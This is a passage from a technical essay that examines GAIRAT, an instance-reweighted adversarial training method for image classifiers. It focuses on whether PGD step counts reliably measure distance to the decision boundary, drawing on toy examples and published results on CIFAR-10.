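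The direct evidence for the third premise in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* is a set of plots. The team took a ResNet-18 after 30 epochs of adversarial training, sampled 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class and computed κ for each image. They fed the unaltered images to the network and compressed its ten logits to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they plotted the classes in pairs and coloured each point by its κ. Points with a low κ generally lay near the border between the two classes, and those with a high κ lay far from it. Cats and dogs were harder to separate than cats and ships.

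These plots show the classifier's outputs, so they are evidence that a low κ goes with a narrow gap between logits. The premise is about distances in pixels, which the plots don't show, and the paper reports no correlation between κ and an estimate of the input margin.

Zhu and colleagues add that images with a high κ look typical of their class, while those with a low κ tend to have strange shapes or confusing backgrounds. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network was right more often when κ was higher. Most of the 2,000 had a κ of 10 and very few had 7, 8 or 9, much as the linear case would suggest. So κ tracks something about how securely the classifier handles an image, which may or may not be distance.

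### Turning the count into a weight

GAIRAT multiplies the loss on each attacked image by a weight ω that never increases as κ increases. Its authors say that finding the best such function is an open problem, and they chose this one heuristically:

ω = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and λ shifts the curve sideways. For K = 10 and λ = −1, the expression inside tanh simplifies to 4 − κ, so an image with κ = 4 gets a weight of exactly 0.5. The table compares this setting with λ = 0 and with the straight-line rule ω = 1 − κ/(K + 1), which the team also tried.

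| κ | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The algorithm then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose a batch of 100 images has 20 with κ = 0, 10 with κ = 4 and 70 with κ = 10. With λ = −1, each image in the first group gets 4% of the total weight, four times its share under standard adversarial training. The 70 guarded images together get less than 0.002%, so they have almost no effect on the update. Under the straight-line rule, they would get about 19%.

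In the team's tests with PGD-20, the tanh rule gave higher robust accuracy than the straight line or a gentler S-curve, with a similar loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Lowering λ shifts more weight to attackable images, which raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 but reduced accuracy on unaltered images further. As λ goes to infinity, every weight approaches 1 and the method becomes standard adversarial training.

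Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack all have κ = 0, so they get the largest weight. The method's definition doesn't require this. The method's paper notes that misclassified images far from the boundary could be discarded as outliers, but it doesn't take that option. A mislabelled picture deep inside another class therefore counts as much as an ambiguous one right beside the boundary. A good measure of distance would not settle the separate dispute over whether attackable images deserve extra weight at all.

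### The burn-in period

GAIRAT starts using these weights only after a burn-in period, during which every ω equals 1 and training is ordinary adversarial training. Early on, the network has barely learned its decision boundary, so an image's distance to it is a poor measure of the image's vulnerability. For example, an untrained ten-class network misclassifies about nine images in ten, and all of those would have κ = 0.

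The burn-in lasted 30 of 100 epochs in the main ResNet-18 experiments and 60 of 120 in the experiments with the larger WRN-32-10. In both, the weights were first applied around the time of the first cut in the learning rate. When the team varied the length, a shorter burn-in gave a larger gain in robust accuracy under PGD-20 but slightly reduced natural accuracy. A longer one gave a small gain without reducing natural accuracy, as expected, since a burn-in that lasts for all of training is standard adversarial training.

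### The original results

The main experiment trained a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with a 60-epoch burn-in and λ = 0. The training attack took ten steps of size 0.007 within a bound of ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255. The figures below are percentages of test images classified correctly, as medians of five runs. PGD+ is a stronger test than PGD-20, with 40 steps from each of five random starts. GAIR-FAT adds GAIRAT's weights to friendly adversarial training.

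| Method | No attack, best checkpoint | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 | 46.79 | 45.80 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points over standard adversarial training under PGD-20 and lost 1.17 points of natural accuracy. The gain is many times the spread between GAIRAT runs, which was about half a point. In this experiment the two methods are identical for the first 60 epochs. Standard training reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 60 or 61 in all five runs and then declined, while GAIRAT kept improving until epoch 90 or 92. The team picked the best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which inflates every method's score somewhat,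 but this can't explain the gap, which was even larger at the end of training.

The PGD+ results are less favorable to GAIRAT. At the best checkpoint, moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for standard training, 2.2 for GAIRAT, and even more for FAT. The claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting also depends on the attack. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-20 fell 5.2 points for standard training and 4.1 for GAIRAT, but under PGD+ it fell 5.2 and 5.3.

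The same pattern appeared when the team added the weights to TRADES on the slightly deeper WRN-34-10, this time with λ = −1. Natural accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 84.88% to 86.99%, and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 56.43% to 63.32%. Under PGD+, which uses more steps and more starting points, accuracy rose only from 54.33% to 56.77%, about a third of the gain under PGD-20. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* concedes that a network trained this way resists PGD better than some other attacks, and later tests with CW and AutoAttack showed how large that difference was.

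## The path-dependence objection

GAIRAT treats κ as a property of the image and takes a high count to mean that the image lies far from the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues object that κ is partly a property of the attack. They call such measures path-dependent because the measures "may change given the same start and end points with different attack paths". They argue that, because the count is unstable, GAIRAT classes some fragile images as safe and gives them almost no weight in training.

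Read literally, that definition covers very little. PGD has no randomness after its starting point, as Durgule notes of his own recorded attacks. Two runs with the same classifier, settings and start therefore follow the same route and give the same κ. κ can change only if something else does, and several things could.

- Route: two attacks begin at the same image and finish at the same image, but cross the decision boundary after different numbers of steps. This is path dependence in the strict sense.
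- Start: the attack begins at a different point in the ε-ball.
- Endpoint: one run finishes at a misclassified image and another gets stuck at a correctly classified one.
- Settings: someone changes the loss, the step size or the momentum.

Wang and colleagues use one name for all of these, but the remedies differ. For example, extra random starts may help with start dependence but do nothing about a badly chosen step size.

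### PGD against a stronger attack on one image

Wang and colleagues' demonstration compares two attacks on a single image, each allowed up to 50 steps. Under ordinary PGD, the loss had almost stopped rising by step 14 and the classifier was still correct after step 50, so κ was 50. Their modified attack, LM-PGD, kept raising the loss and fooled the classifier at step 15 according to the text, or step 14 according to the figure's caption.

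LM-PGD adds momentum and a line search to PGD. Each move includes 0.8 of the previous move, and the line search tries step sizes between 4/255 and 6/255 and keeps whichever gives the highest loss. After iteration 15 the step size is zero, so only momentum moves the input.

One such image proves that κ can reach its maximum while an adversarial example exists in the ball, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The search range ends at the iteration where the attack succeeded, which suggests that the team fitted the settings to the example. The two attacks also finished at different images, one classified correctly and the other not, so this is a case of settings dependence and endpoint dependence and doesn't illustrate the team's own definition.

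This example also differs from GAIRAT's setup, which uses K = 10. Neither attack had succeeded after ten steps, so both would have given this image a κ of 10, and GAIRAT would have marked it as safe with either attack.

Wang and colleagues reject the obvious fix of counting LM-PGD's steps instead, for two reasons. LM-PGD still follows gradients, so its count still depends on its path. Its steps also vary in length, which makes the count hard to interpret. The second problem is severe with their settings. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction travels at least 4/255 in the first step and 7.2/255 in the second, so under the usual bound of 8/255 it reaches the edge of the ball in two steps. After that, the step count no longer reflects how far that pixel has moved.

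Ordinary PGD has a milder form of the same problem. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports that in a seven-step attack on a robust ResNet-18, the average change per pixel fell from 0.0167 at the first step to 0.0032 at the seventh. PGD moves every pixel by the full α unless a limit stops it, so the decline means that limits were stopping more and more pixels. Multiplying κ by a constant α still counts the seventh step as heavily as the first.

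### A one-dimensional example

A toy classifier with two classes and one pixel shows how these kinds of dependence arise. Let u be the change to the pixel in units of 1/255, with the original image at u = 0, and take ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 10. The logit margin is

m(u) = 2.5 − |u + 0.5| for u below −0.5

m(u) = 2.5 − 0.3(u + 0.5) for u from −0.5 to 5

m(u) = 0.85 + 0.3(u − 5) for u above 5

The classifier is correct when m is positive, and a tie counts as an error. With two classes, raising the cross-entropy is the same as lowering m.

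The margin peaks just to the left of the original image. Left of the peak it falls steeply and reaches zero at u = −3, so the true distance to the boundary is 3. To the right it falls gently to 0.85 at u = 5 and then rises again without reaching zero.

At the original image, the gradient reflects only the gentle slope, so PGD moves right. It visits 2, 4 and 6, turns back to 4, and alternates between 4 and 6 until it has used all its steps. So κ is 10 and κ × α is 20, for an image at a distance of 3. If the attack starts at −1.5 instead, on the other side of the peak, its first step takes it to −3.5, where the classifier errs, and κ is 1.

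Real attacks can get stuck in the same way. *WITCHcraft* (2019) describes a version of PGD that draws a random step size for each pixel, partly so that it doesn't easily stagnate or oscillate between two fixed points.

If the start is uniformly random in the ball, κ can take four values:

| Starting point | Share of starts | κ |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to −3 | 31.25% | 0 |
| −3 to −1 | 12.5% | 1 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 3.125% | 2 |
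| −0.5 to 8 | 53.125% | 10 |

GAIRAT's pseudo-code starts at the original image, so it would always return 10. Its training runs use random starts, so they could return any of the four. With λ = −1, this image's weight before normalisation would be close to 1 on 47% of draws and close to 0 on the rest, though neither the image nor the classifier had changed.

With α = 1, the attack from −1.5 takes two steps instead of one and finishes at −8, the same place as with α = 2. This is path dependence in Wang and colleagues' strict sense, but it is harmless here because κ × α equals 2 in both cases. With a step of 16, Auto-PGD's initial step size, plain PGD goes from 0 to 8 and then to −8, so it escapes the trap and κ is 2. With momentum of 0.8 and α = 2, the attack stays trapped, moving between about 1.7 and 7.4 over ten steps without getting back over the peak. This supports the first of the two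 reasons for not counting a momentum attack's steps.

The loss also affects κ. In the version of GAIRAT for TRADES, set out in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, the attack increases the divergence between the probabilities on the attacked image and those on the original. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the original image, so the attack first adds a little random noise. In the toy example, noise to the right sends the attack into the trap, giving a κ of 10, while noise to the left sends it to about −2 and then −4, giving a κ of 2. The two outcomes are about equally likely, however small the noise.

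### From one pixel to thousands

The peak near the original image is realistic, because training raises the margin at the training images themselves. However, much of the spread in the counts comes from using only one pixel.

The linear classifier in the earlier example relies equally on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a random start typically moves the score by only about 1% of what the attacker could achieve with the whole ε, because random changes mostly cancel out. The step count will therefore hardly vary from one random start to the next, unless the image is at the threshold between two counts.

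However, the distance estimate κ × α will be systematically too high, because half the pixels start on the wrong side of their original values and have further to travel. With steps of ε/4, an image at a distance of 0.9ε takes four steps from the original image but six from almost any random start. Six steps make κ × α equal to 1.5ε, which overestimates the distance by two thirds even though every pixel moves in a straight line. So in GAIRAT's training runs, the number of steps does not closely match the distance even for a linear classifier.

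In a deep network, different starting points may also lead to different outcomes, which average accuracy can hide. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, a seven-step attack left 43.2% of images correctly classified when it started from random points and 43.27% when it started from the original images, but the correctly classified images may not have been the same in both cases.

Restarts are more informative. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network kept 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD without restarts. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, ran the attack with 1,000 random starts on a sample of 1,000 images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. If the sample was representative, about one in thirteen images that survive a single run would be misclassified from another start. For those images, κ can be at its maximum on one run and lower on another.

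So reversals like the one in the toy example happen on a minority of images. But the figure covers only success and failure after 100 steps. An image on which PGD always succeeds could still have a κ of 2 from one start and 6 from another, and final accuracies would not show this difference.

### Averaging over several starts

Running the attack from several starts and averaging the step counts would make κ more repeatable. In the toy example, the average settles at 5.5. But a repeatable average may still not measure vulnerability.

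A second image, with the same ε, α and K, has a margin that falls linearly from right to left and reaches zero at u = −6. PGD succeeds from every start, and κ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, so the average is 3.5. Averaging removes the noise but still ranks the two images in the wrong order, because the second image has the lower average count even though it lies twice as far from its boundary as the first and has a smaller share of misclassified neighbours (12.5% against 31.25%).

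GAIRAT already does some averaging of this kind, because it draws a new random start each time it attacks an image. If the classifier stayed the same and λ = −1, the weights before normalisation would average 0.47 for the first image and 0.56 for the second over many epochs, so the second image would still get more weight despite being safer.

Taking the minimum over the starts is better at exposing a vulnerable image. With five starts, there is a 96% chance that at least one run fools the classifier on the first image. But there is an 85% chance that at least one start is misclassified before the attack takes a step, which makes the minimum zero. As the number of starts grows, the minimum falls to zero for the second image too, and the measure no longer distinguishes the two. Random starts land on errors far less often when there are thousands of pixels, but a start that happens to lie near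 the boundary still lowers the minimum, even though the measure is meant to show how near the original image lies. Recording the distance from the original to each misclassified point would measure that directly, and would turn the procedure into a crude minimum-perturbation attack that doesn't need to count steps.

The minimum also depends on how the starts are chosen. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) tests starts picked to push the classifier's outputs in varied directions. These starts worked better than ordinary random ones as restarts accumulated, although the first was sometimes worse. A tuned attack of this type consistently beat the best existing attack only after 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on MNIST. Even 20 starts per image would multiply the attack's computation in every training batch by twenty, and much of κ's appeal was that it required almost no extra computation.

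### Whether the ranking survives

A defender of the count can grant that individual values are noisy but argue that only the order of the images matters. Two findings offer some support. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) ranks images by the size of the perturbation an attack needs, using the single-step fast gradient sign method and then eight-step PGD. Across three architectures, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 would mean identical order) was 0.84 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 to 0.95 on CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues compared the losses of attacked training images on two adversarially trained networks, a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.78. If there were no ties, the networks agreed on which image had the higher loss in 89% of pairs.

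Both results suggest that being easy to attack is largely a stable trait of an image. But neither involves step counts, and there are reasons to expect a count to do worse. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's final loss hardly varies with the starting point. This stability helps a ranking by loss, but may not extend to a ranking by κ. Two gradient attacks can also agree because both make the same mistake. In the toy example, the fast gradient sign method and PGD both move to the right from the original image.

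The size of the noise also matters. A ranking can stay largely intact despite many one-step errors, but an image whose step count swings between 1 and 10 moves past nearly every other image in the batch. Even a one-step error can change an image's weight substantially, depending on where it falls. With λ = −1, going from κ = 0 to κ = 1 lowers the weight by about 0.2%, while going from 4 to 5 cuts it from 0.5 to 0.12.

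### How straight the routes are

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* defends the measure on the grounds that adversarial training has a smoothing effect, which should leave PGD with few traps and a nearly straight route.

There is good evidence that adversarial training has this effect. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 further on adversarial examples and found that the loss then curved much less sharply around 100 test images. Under attacks at ε = 4/255, the original network correctly classified 38.0% of CIFAR-10 images after one gradient step and 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The 19 further steps now gained the attacker only about four points, so the first gradient must usually have pointed in a useful direction.

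They also found that the gradient had come to line up with the direction in which the loss curves most, with an average cosine of 0.90, up from 0.43. Moving along such a direction changes the gradient's length more than its direction, which again favours straight routes. (PGD follows the gradient's signs and not the gradient itself, so the argument is only approximate.)

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the remaining non-linearity as the gap between the loss in the ε-ball and a straight-line prediction from the gradient at the original image. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the gap was on the order of 10 when the training attack had only one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 when it had four or more. GAIRAT trains with ten steps, so its gap should also be small. In the toy example, the gap reaches about 5, at u = −8. A gap near 0.1 is too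 small for such a trap around a typical image, though a minority of images could be exceptions.

This is the best of the replies, and it makes the toy example look like a rare case in a well-trained network. But nearly linear loss on one network doesn't guarantee straight routes on another. Durgule measured the cosine between successive gradients at the start of each attack on his two Fashion-MNIST networks. It averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and only 0.198 for the more robust network, trained at ε = 0.2. If the entries of the gradients followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, about 77% of pixels would keep their direction from one gradient to the next in the first network and 56% in the second, compared with 50% by chance. The routes in the second network straightened later in the attack. These are very small networks trained on simple pictures, so the result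 is a reason for caution about the reply rather than a refutation of it.

GAIRAT may also weaken the smoothing it relies on. At λ = −1, the attacked versions of guarded images have almost no influence on training, so any smoothness in the loss around a guarded image has to come from training on other images or remain from the burn-in period. The smoothness measurements come from networks trained without GAIRAT's weights.

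### Vulnerability to the training attack alone

A more modest defence does not rely on attack steps measuring distance. PGD generates the attacked images used in training, so perhaps the weights only need to reflect what PGD can do.

The toy example gives this some support. The run from the original image ends at u = 4, where the loss is about 0.28. A large weight there would teach the classifier about u = 4 and do nothing about the errors to the left of −3. The run from −1.5 ends at −8, with a loss of about 5.0, and its κ of 1 gives it a weight near 1. In both cases the count fits the attacked image used in training, because κ exactly describes the run that produced that image.

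This defence gives up GAIRAT's geometric argument, which was that some images deserve more weight because they lie close to the boundary. It also ties success to PGD. The GAIRAT team accept this limit, arguing that nobody can expect a method built on one attack to stop them all. That is true, but standard adversarial training also relies on PGD. If both methods shared the limitation, a change of attack should hurt them about equally, but Wang and colleagues found that GAIRAT falls well below standard training under the CW attack.

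### The missing measurement

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, repeat the objection in stronger terms, calling κ "heavily dependent on the optimization path taken by PGD". Their argument is that the loss surface isn't convex, so an attack with a limited number of steps can get stuck, as gradient methods do elsewhere. For a demonstration they point to GAIRAT's vulnerability to AutoAttack. This is indirect evidence at best. A network trained with perfectly measured distances might be just as vulnerable, if concentrating nearly all the weight on a few images is itself a mistake. (They have similar doubts about margins computed from the classifier's outputs.)

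Two direct tests would settle most of the dispute. The first is to run PGD from many starts on each image and compare the spread of κ within images to the spread between them. The second is to correlate κ with the distances found by a minimum-perturbation attack. No published study appears to have done either for adversarially trained networks. Durgule recorded the step of first failure for 3,000 images per network, but used only one random start per image. Wang and colleagues plotted probability margins for training images grouped by κ and found wide scatter within each group. They took the scatter as a sign that κ is unstable, but it shows only that the two proxies disagree, and either one could be inaccurate.

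Researchers have continued to use the step count. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023), which studies training across many devices, weights images by the smallest number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack and treats this number as an approximate distance to the decision boundary.

The closest thing to a validity test is in *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which addresses a different problem, detecting adversarial images. Such images usually lie just across a decision boundary, so a further attack should move them back quickly. Zhao, Yang and colleagues plotted attack time against an estimate of the input margin for 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images. They judged that the two rose together but gave no correlation coefficient. The plots use JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time and is quite unlike PGD.

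Their detection results are more useful here, because one of their detectors counts the iterations of BIM, which is PGD without a random start. The table shows that detector's performance on CIFAR-10 alongside the estimated margins. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unaltered image needs more iterations than a randomly chosen adversarial one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack that made the adversarial images | Average margin of unaltered images, as a multiple of that of adversarial ones | AUROC of the BIM count |
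|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.4 | 0.712 |
| BIM | 11.7 | 0.864 |
| JSMA | 30.1 | 0.955 |
| CW | 770 | 0.998 |

The count separates the groups better as their margins move further apart, as one would expect if it tracked distance. It is nearly perfect when the margins differ by a factor of hundreds. But a weighting method has to tell apart images that are 4/255 and 6/255 from the boundary, a ratio of only 1.5. In the first row, which is the comparable one, the count orders a pair of images correctly about 71% of the time. Zhao and colleagues partly blame the network, which had a test accuracy of only 80.3%, and suggest that adversarial training might improve the result.

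## Few values and a ceiling: what a step count cannot distinguish

κ is a coarse measure because with K = 10 it has only eleven possible values. This would be true even if PGD always took the same straight route to the boundary and κ never varied between runs. Wang and colleagues treat this coarseness as a fault separate from path dependence, and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) repeats both criticisms.

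A measure can have few values without depending on the attack's path, and the reverse is also possible. An exact distance rounded up to the next multiple of 2/255 has few values, but it doesn't depend on any attack. Conversely, suppose the logit margin is 0.4 after two steps of PGD and −0.6 after three. A straight line between those values crosses zero at 2.4 steps. Recording 2.4 instead of 3 would make the count continuous with almost no extra computation, since PGD already computes the logits at every step, but the count would depend on the attack's path as much as before. For a two-class linear classifier attacked from the original image, the fractional count multiplied by the step size gives the exact distance. For example, an image 5/255 from the boundary crosses it after 2.5 steps of 2/255.

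The small number of values is easy to fix and does limited harm by itself. If images were spread evenly over the eleven values, only about 9% of pairs would be tied. But in the earlier batch of 100 images, 20 have κ = 0, 10 have κ = 4 and 70 have κ = 10, so 54% of pairs are tied. Even if κ ordered every other pair correctly, its Kendall correlation with true distance would be only 0.46. About nine in ten of those ties are between images at the maximum, where fractional counts can't help because the attack recorded no crossing.

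### What a count proves about distance

For attacks that start at the original image, κα is an upper bound on the input margin d whenever κ is below K. The projection adds a limit of ε:

d(x) ≤ min(κα, ε)

This holds even if the classifier recovers after its first error, because the extra counts only make κ larger.

With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, the bound reaches 8/255 at step four and stays there, so an error at step nine proves no more about distance than an error at step four. GAIRAT's main experiment used slightly different settings, α = 0.007 and ε = 0.031, so the bound stops growing at step five.

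The step count gives no lower bound on an image's distance to the decision boundary. If κ is 4, the classifier was correct at four points on PGD's path, but there may be an error much closer to the original in another direction. So a κ of 1 for one image and 4 for another doesn't prove that the first is closer to the boundary. To conclude that, we would also have to assume that PGD's path was nearly straight.

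A random start weakens even the upper bound on d, because the attack may begin anywhere in the ball. An error at any step, including step zero, then proves only that d is at most ε. Recording the starting point wouldn't help much. The largest of 3,072 random pixel changes is on average within 0.03% of ε, so under the per-pixel measure almost every random start lies at the edge of the ball. A κ of 0 usually means that the original image is misclassified or nearly so, because random changes mostly cancel out, but this is only likely and doesn't give a tighter bound on d.

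The table compares these guarantees with what κ would mean for a linear classifier. Distances are in units of 1/255, with α = 2, ε = 8 and K = 10. The last column assumes that the classifier relies equally on all 3,072 pixel values. It ignores the limits on pixel values and the small variation between random starts.

| κ | Proved for any network, original start | Linear classifier, original start | Linear classifier, random start |
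|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | at most 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.9 |
| 2 | at most 4 | 2 to 4 | 1.9 to 3.5 |
| 3 | at most 6 | 4 to 6 | 3.5 to 4.9 |
| 4 | at most 8 | 6 to 8 | 4.9 to 6.0 |
| 5 | at most 8 | cannot occur | 6.0 to 6.9 |
| 6 | at most 8 | cannot occur | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| 7 | at most 8 | cannot occur | 7.5 to 7.9 |
| 8 | at most 8 | cannot occur | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| 9 | at most 8 | cannot occur | cannot occur |
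| 10 | nothing | over 8 | over 8 |

When the attack starts at the original image, counts from 5 to 9 require a bent route, so they reflect how hard the search was. With a random start, counts from 5 to 8 can still reflect distance, but the range of distances each count covers shrinks quickly as the count rises. Counts of 7 and 8 together cover only half a unit, while a count of 1 covers nearly two. On a deep network, κ doesn't distinguish a straight route to a boundary near the edge of the ball from a winding route to a much closer one, since either might give a κ of 7.

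A κ of 10 guarantees nothing in either case. The linear columns give "over 8" only because PGD always finds an adversarial example of a linear classifier when one exists.

### Why images collect at the maximum

Adversarial training is meant to produce a network that labels attacked images correctly, so it pushes images towards κ = K. Where this works, the next attack on the same image is more likely to fail, and an image that the network still labels correctly after every step has a κ of 10.

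This would explain the jump in guarded images when the GAIRAT team cut the learning rate, because a lower rate lets a network fit the attacked training images more closely. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* plots the mean and median κ at each epoch. Once more than half of the images survive, the median is 10 and can't rise further. An image whose distance then grows from 9/255 to 15/255 keeps the same count. Statisticians call this censoring. For example, researchers who end a study after ten years can't rank the surviving participants by lifespan.

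Ties become more common as training succeeds. Dong and colleagues' large network reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. If 99% of images had a κ of 10 on such a network, 98% of pairs would be tied. If every image in a batch of 128 had a κ of 10, all would get equal weight, as in standard adversarial training. If one of them were replaced with a misclassified image, the misclassified image would get 99.9% of the total weight under GAIRAT's weighting rule with λ = −1.

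The GAIRAT paper treats the pile-up as a reason for reweighting. It also reports that when friendly adversarial training allowed only a few attack steps after the first error, robust overfitting didn't appear and adding GAIRAT's weights neither helped nor hurt. The paper attributes this to guarded images accumulating too slowly to crowd out the attackable ones. The result fits that account, but the experiment also changed the images used in training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pile-up.

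Durgule's histograms of first failures on Fashion-MNIST, from 20-step attacks at ε = 0.1, show that images can cluster at either end of the scale. Failures spiked sharply right after the first step on a network without adversarial training, and at the last step on the network adversarially trained at ε = 0.2. He describes the failures on the network trained at ε = 0.1 as scattered. These counts help distinguish networks, but a weighting method has to distinguish images on the same network, and images within a spike have the same count. Durgule's accuracy figures imply that, of the images labelled correctly before the attack, about 85% on the ε = 0.1 network and 89% on the ε = 0.2 network survived it from all three random starts, so the timing of failure can separate only the remaining 15% and 11%.

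### Safe images and missed ones

Some images at κ = 10 have no adversarial example in the ball. Others have one that PGD missed, and a few were misclassified at the tenth step, which GAIRAT's algorithm never checks.

A stronger attack gives a minimum for the number of vulnerable images that a weaker one misses. In Wang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, 48.91% of test images survived PGD-100 and 44.90% survived AutoAttack, so at least 8% of the PGD-100 survivors were vulnerable. Fakorede and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 and reported 51.58% and 47.92%, which gives at least 7%. For networks trained with GAIRAT, the same calculation gives about 40% in both studies. The true shares may be higher because AutoAttack can miss images too, and the ten-step attack used to compute κ in training usually misses more than PGD-100 does. All these figures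 come from test images, so the shares among training images may differ.

Wang and colleagues' evidence about this group is a histogram of κ for CIFAR-10 images. They call a small part of the bar at 10 critical data. They argue that GAIRAT wrongly treats these images as safe, and that ignoring them makes the trained classifier much less accurate under the CW attack.

The text doesn't define "critical", but the legend in Wang and colleagues' conference version labels the two colours "success" and "fail". The blue images are most likely those on which the attack succeeded, in which case it must have done so at the last step. This recording error is easy to fix. Training already runs the classifier on the final image to compute its loss, so one more comparison of labels would separate these images from those that survived the attack, which could then have a κ of 11. The images that PGD missed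 are a harder problem, and a histogram made with PGD alone can't reveal them. The histogram also doesn't connect the blue images to the loss of accuracy under CW. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proportion of blue images seems low, and they report no experiment that corrects only those images' weights.

### Probability margins grouped by count

Wang and colleagues base their charge of instability both on the scatter of probability margins within each κ group and on the similarity of margins between groups with large counts. In their box plot of margins on unaltered images, each box covers the middle half of a group's margins, with a line at the median. The boxes for large counts, such as 7 and 9, are centred at similar margins, and there are many outliers.

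The similar centres are to be expected from the bound, since counts of 7 and 9 imply the same thing about distance. The outliers are weaker evidence. According to the caption, the whiskers mark off the bottom and top 5% of each group, and everything beyond them is an outlier. About a tenth of the images in any large group would then be outliers, however well κ worked. If the plot includes all 50,000 training images, about 5,000 of them would be outliers.

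The scatter reflects disagreement between two proxies, step count and probability margin, and the margin also changes with the scale of the logits. A box plot of estimated distance by step count could show whether inputs with counts of 7 and 9 differ in distance even though their probability margins look alike.

### Smaller steps and a higher maximum

One remedy is to take smaller steps and allow more of them, but both changes are necessary. Raising K alone adds counts that all have the same bound of ε. Reducing α alone can leave more images at the ceiling. For example, ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image can move a pixel only 5/255, so every image between 5/255 and 8/255 from its boundary would get κ = 10.

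With α = 0.25/255 and K = 80, the attack could move a pixel as far in total as before, and the bound would have 32 levels below the maximum instead of four. For the linear classifier attacked from the original image, the rounding error would fall from just under 2/255 to just under 0.25/255. The fractional count achieves the same gain in resolution without extra steps.

Longer attacks also succeed on some images that shorter ones miss. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to keep its logits small, using PGD on the CW loss. Accuracy was 49.73% after 20 steps, 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000. The first 80 extra steps lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and the next 900 by only 1.4. With a limit of 100 steps instead of 20, about one in seven of the images that survived 20 steps would no longer be at the ceiling.

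Training time rises almost linearly with the number of attack steps. In *TAET* (2025), which studies adversarial training on datasets with very unequal class sizes, an epoch took 54 seconds with five steps, 85 with ten, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, or about six seconds for each added step. At that rate, an epoch with 80 steps would take nearly nine minutes, six times as long as one with ten. *TAET* recommends ten steps as a compromise. A developer could train with the ten-step attack and run the longer one only every few epochs to update the counts, but the weights based on those counts would then reflect an earlier state of the network.

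The GAIRAT paper evaluated its networks using PGD with 10 to 100 small steps of 0.025ε each, and concluded from the results that the attacks had converged. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most a quarter of ε, and crossing the ball takes 80, so the shorter attacks were weak. The longer ones could reach any point in the ball, but results that level off don't show that no adversarial example remains, because they also level off when an attack is stuck.

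The one-dimensional example shows why. With α = 0.25 and K = 80, PGD from the original image moves right to u = 5 and then alternates between 5 and 5.25 until its steps run out. The true distance is still 3, and κ is still at its maximum. Random starts to the right of −0.5, which are 53% of the total, still get stuck in the same place. Smaller steps refine the counts only for starts from which PGD already succeeded.

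Finding the missed images requires a different attack, but a small change can be enough. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits inside PGD and found that a GAIRAT-trained network was vulnerable to such attacks.

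## What stronger attacks showed about step-count weighting

Wang and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's poor accuracy under CW to the unreliable step count, but the cause could also be GAIRAT's very steep weighting rule. There are also two separate results to explain. GAIRAT networks are more accurate than networks from standard adversarial training under PGD, but less accurate under several other attacks.

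### Multiplying the logits

Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits inside PGD by a constant. This doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so any image that fools the scaled network also fools the original. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. The unscaled figures come from the GAIRAT team and are for the last checkpoint of the WRN-32-10.

| Attack | GAIRAT, logits unchanged | GAIRAT, logits × 10 | Standard AT, logits unchanged |
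|---|---|---|---|
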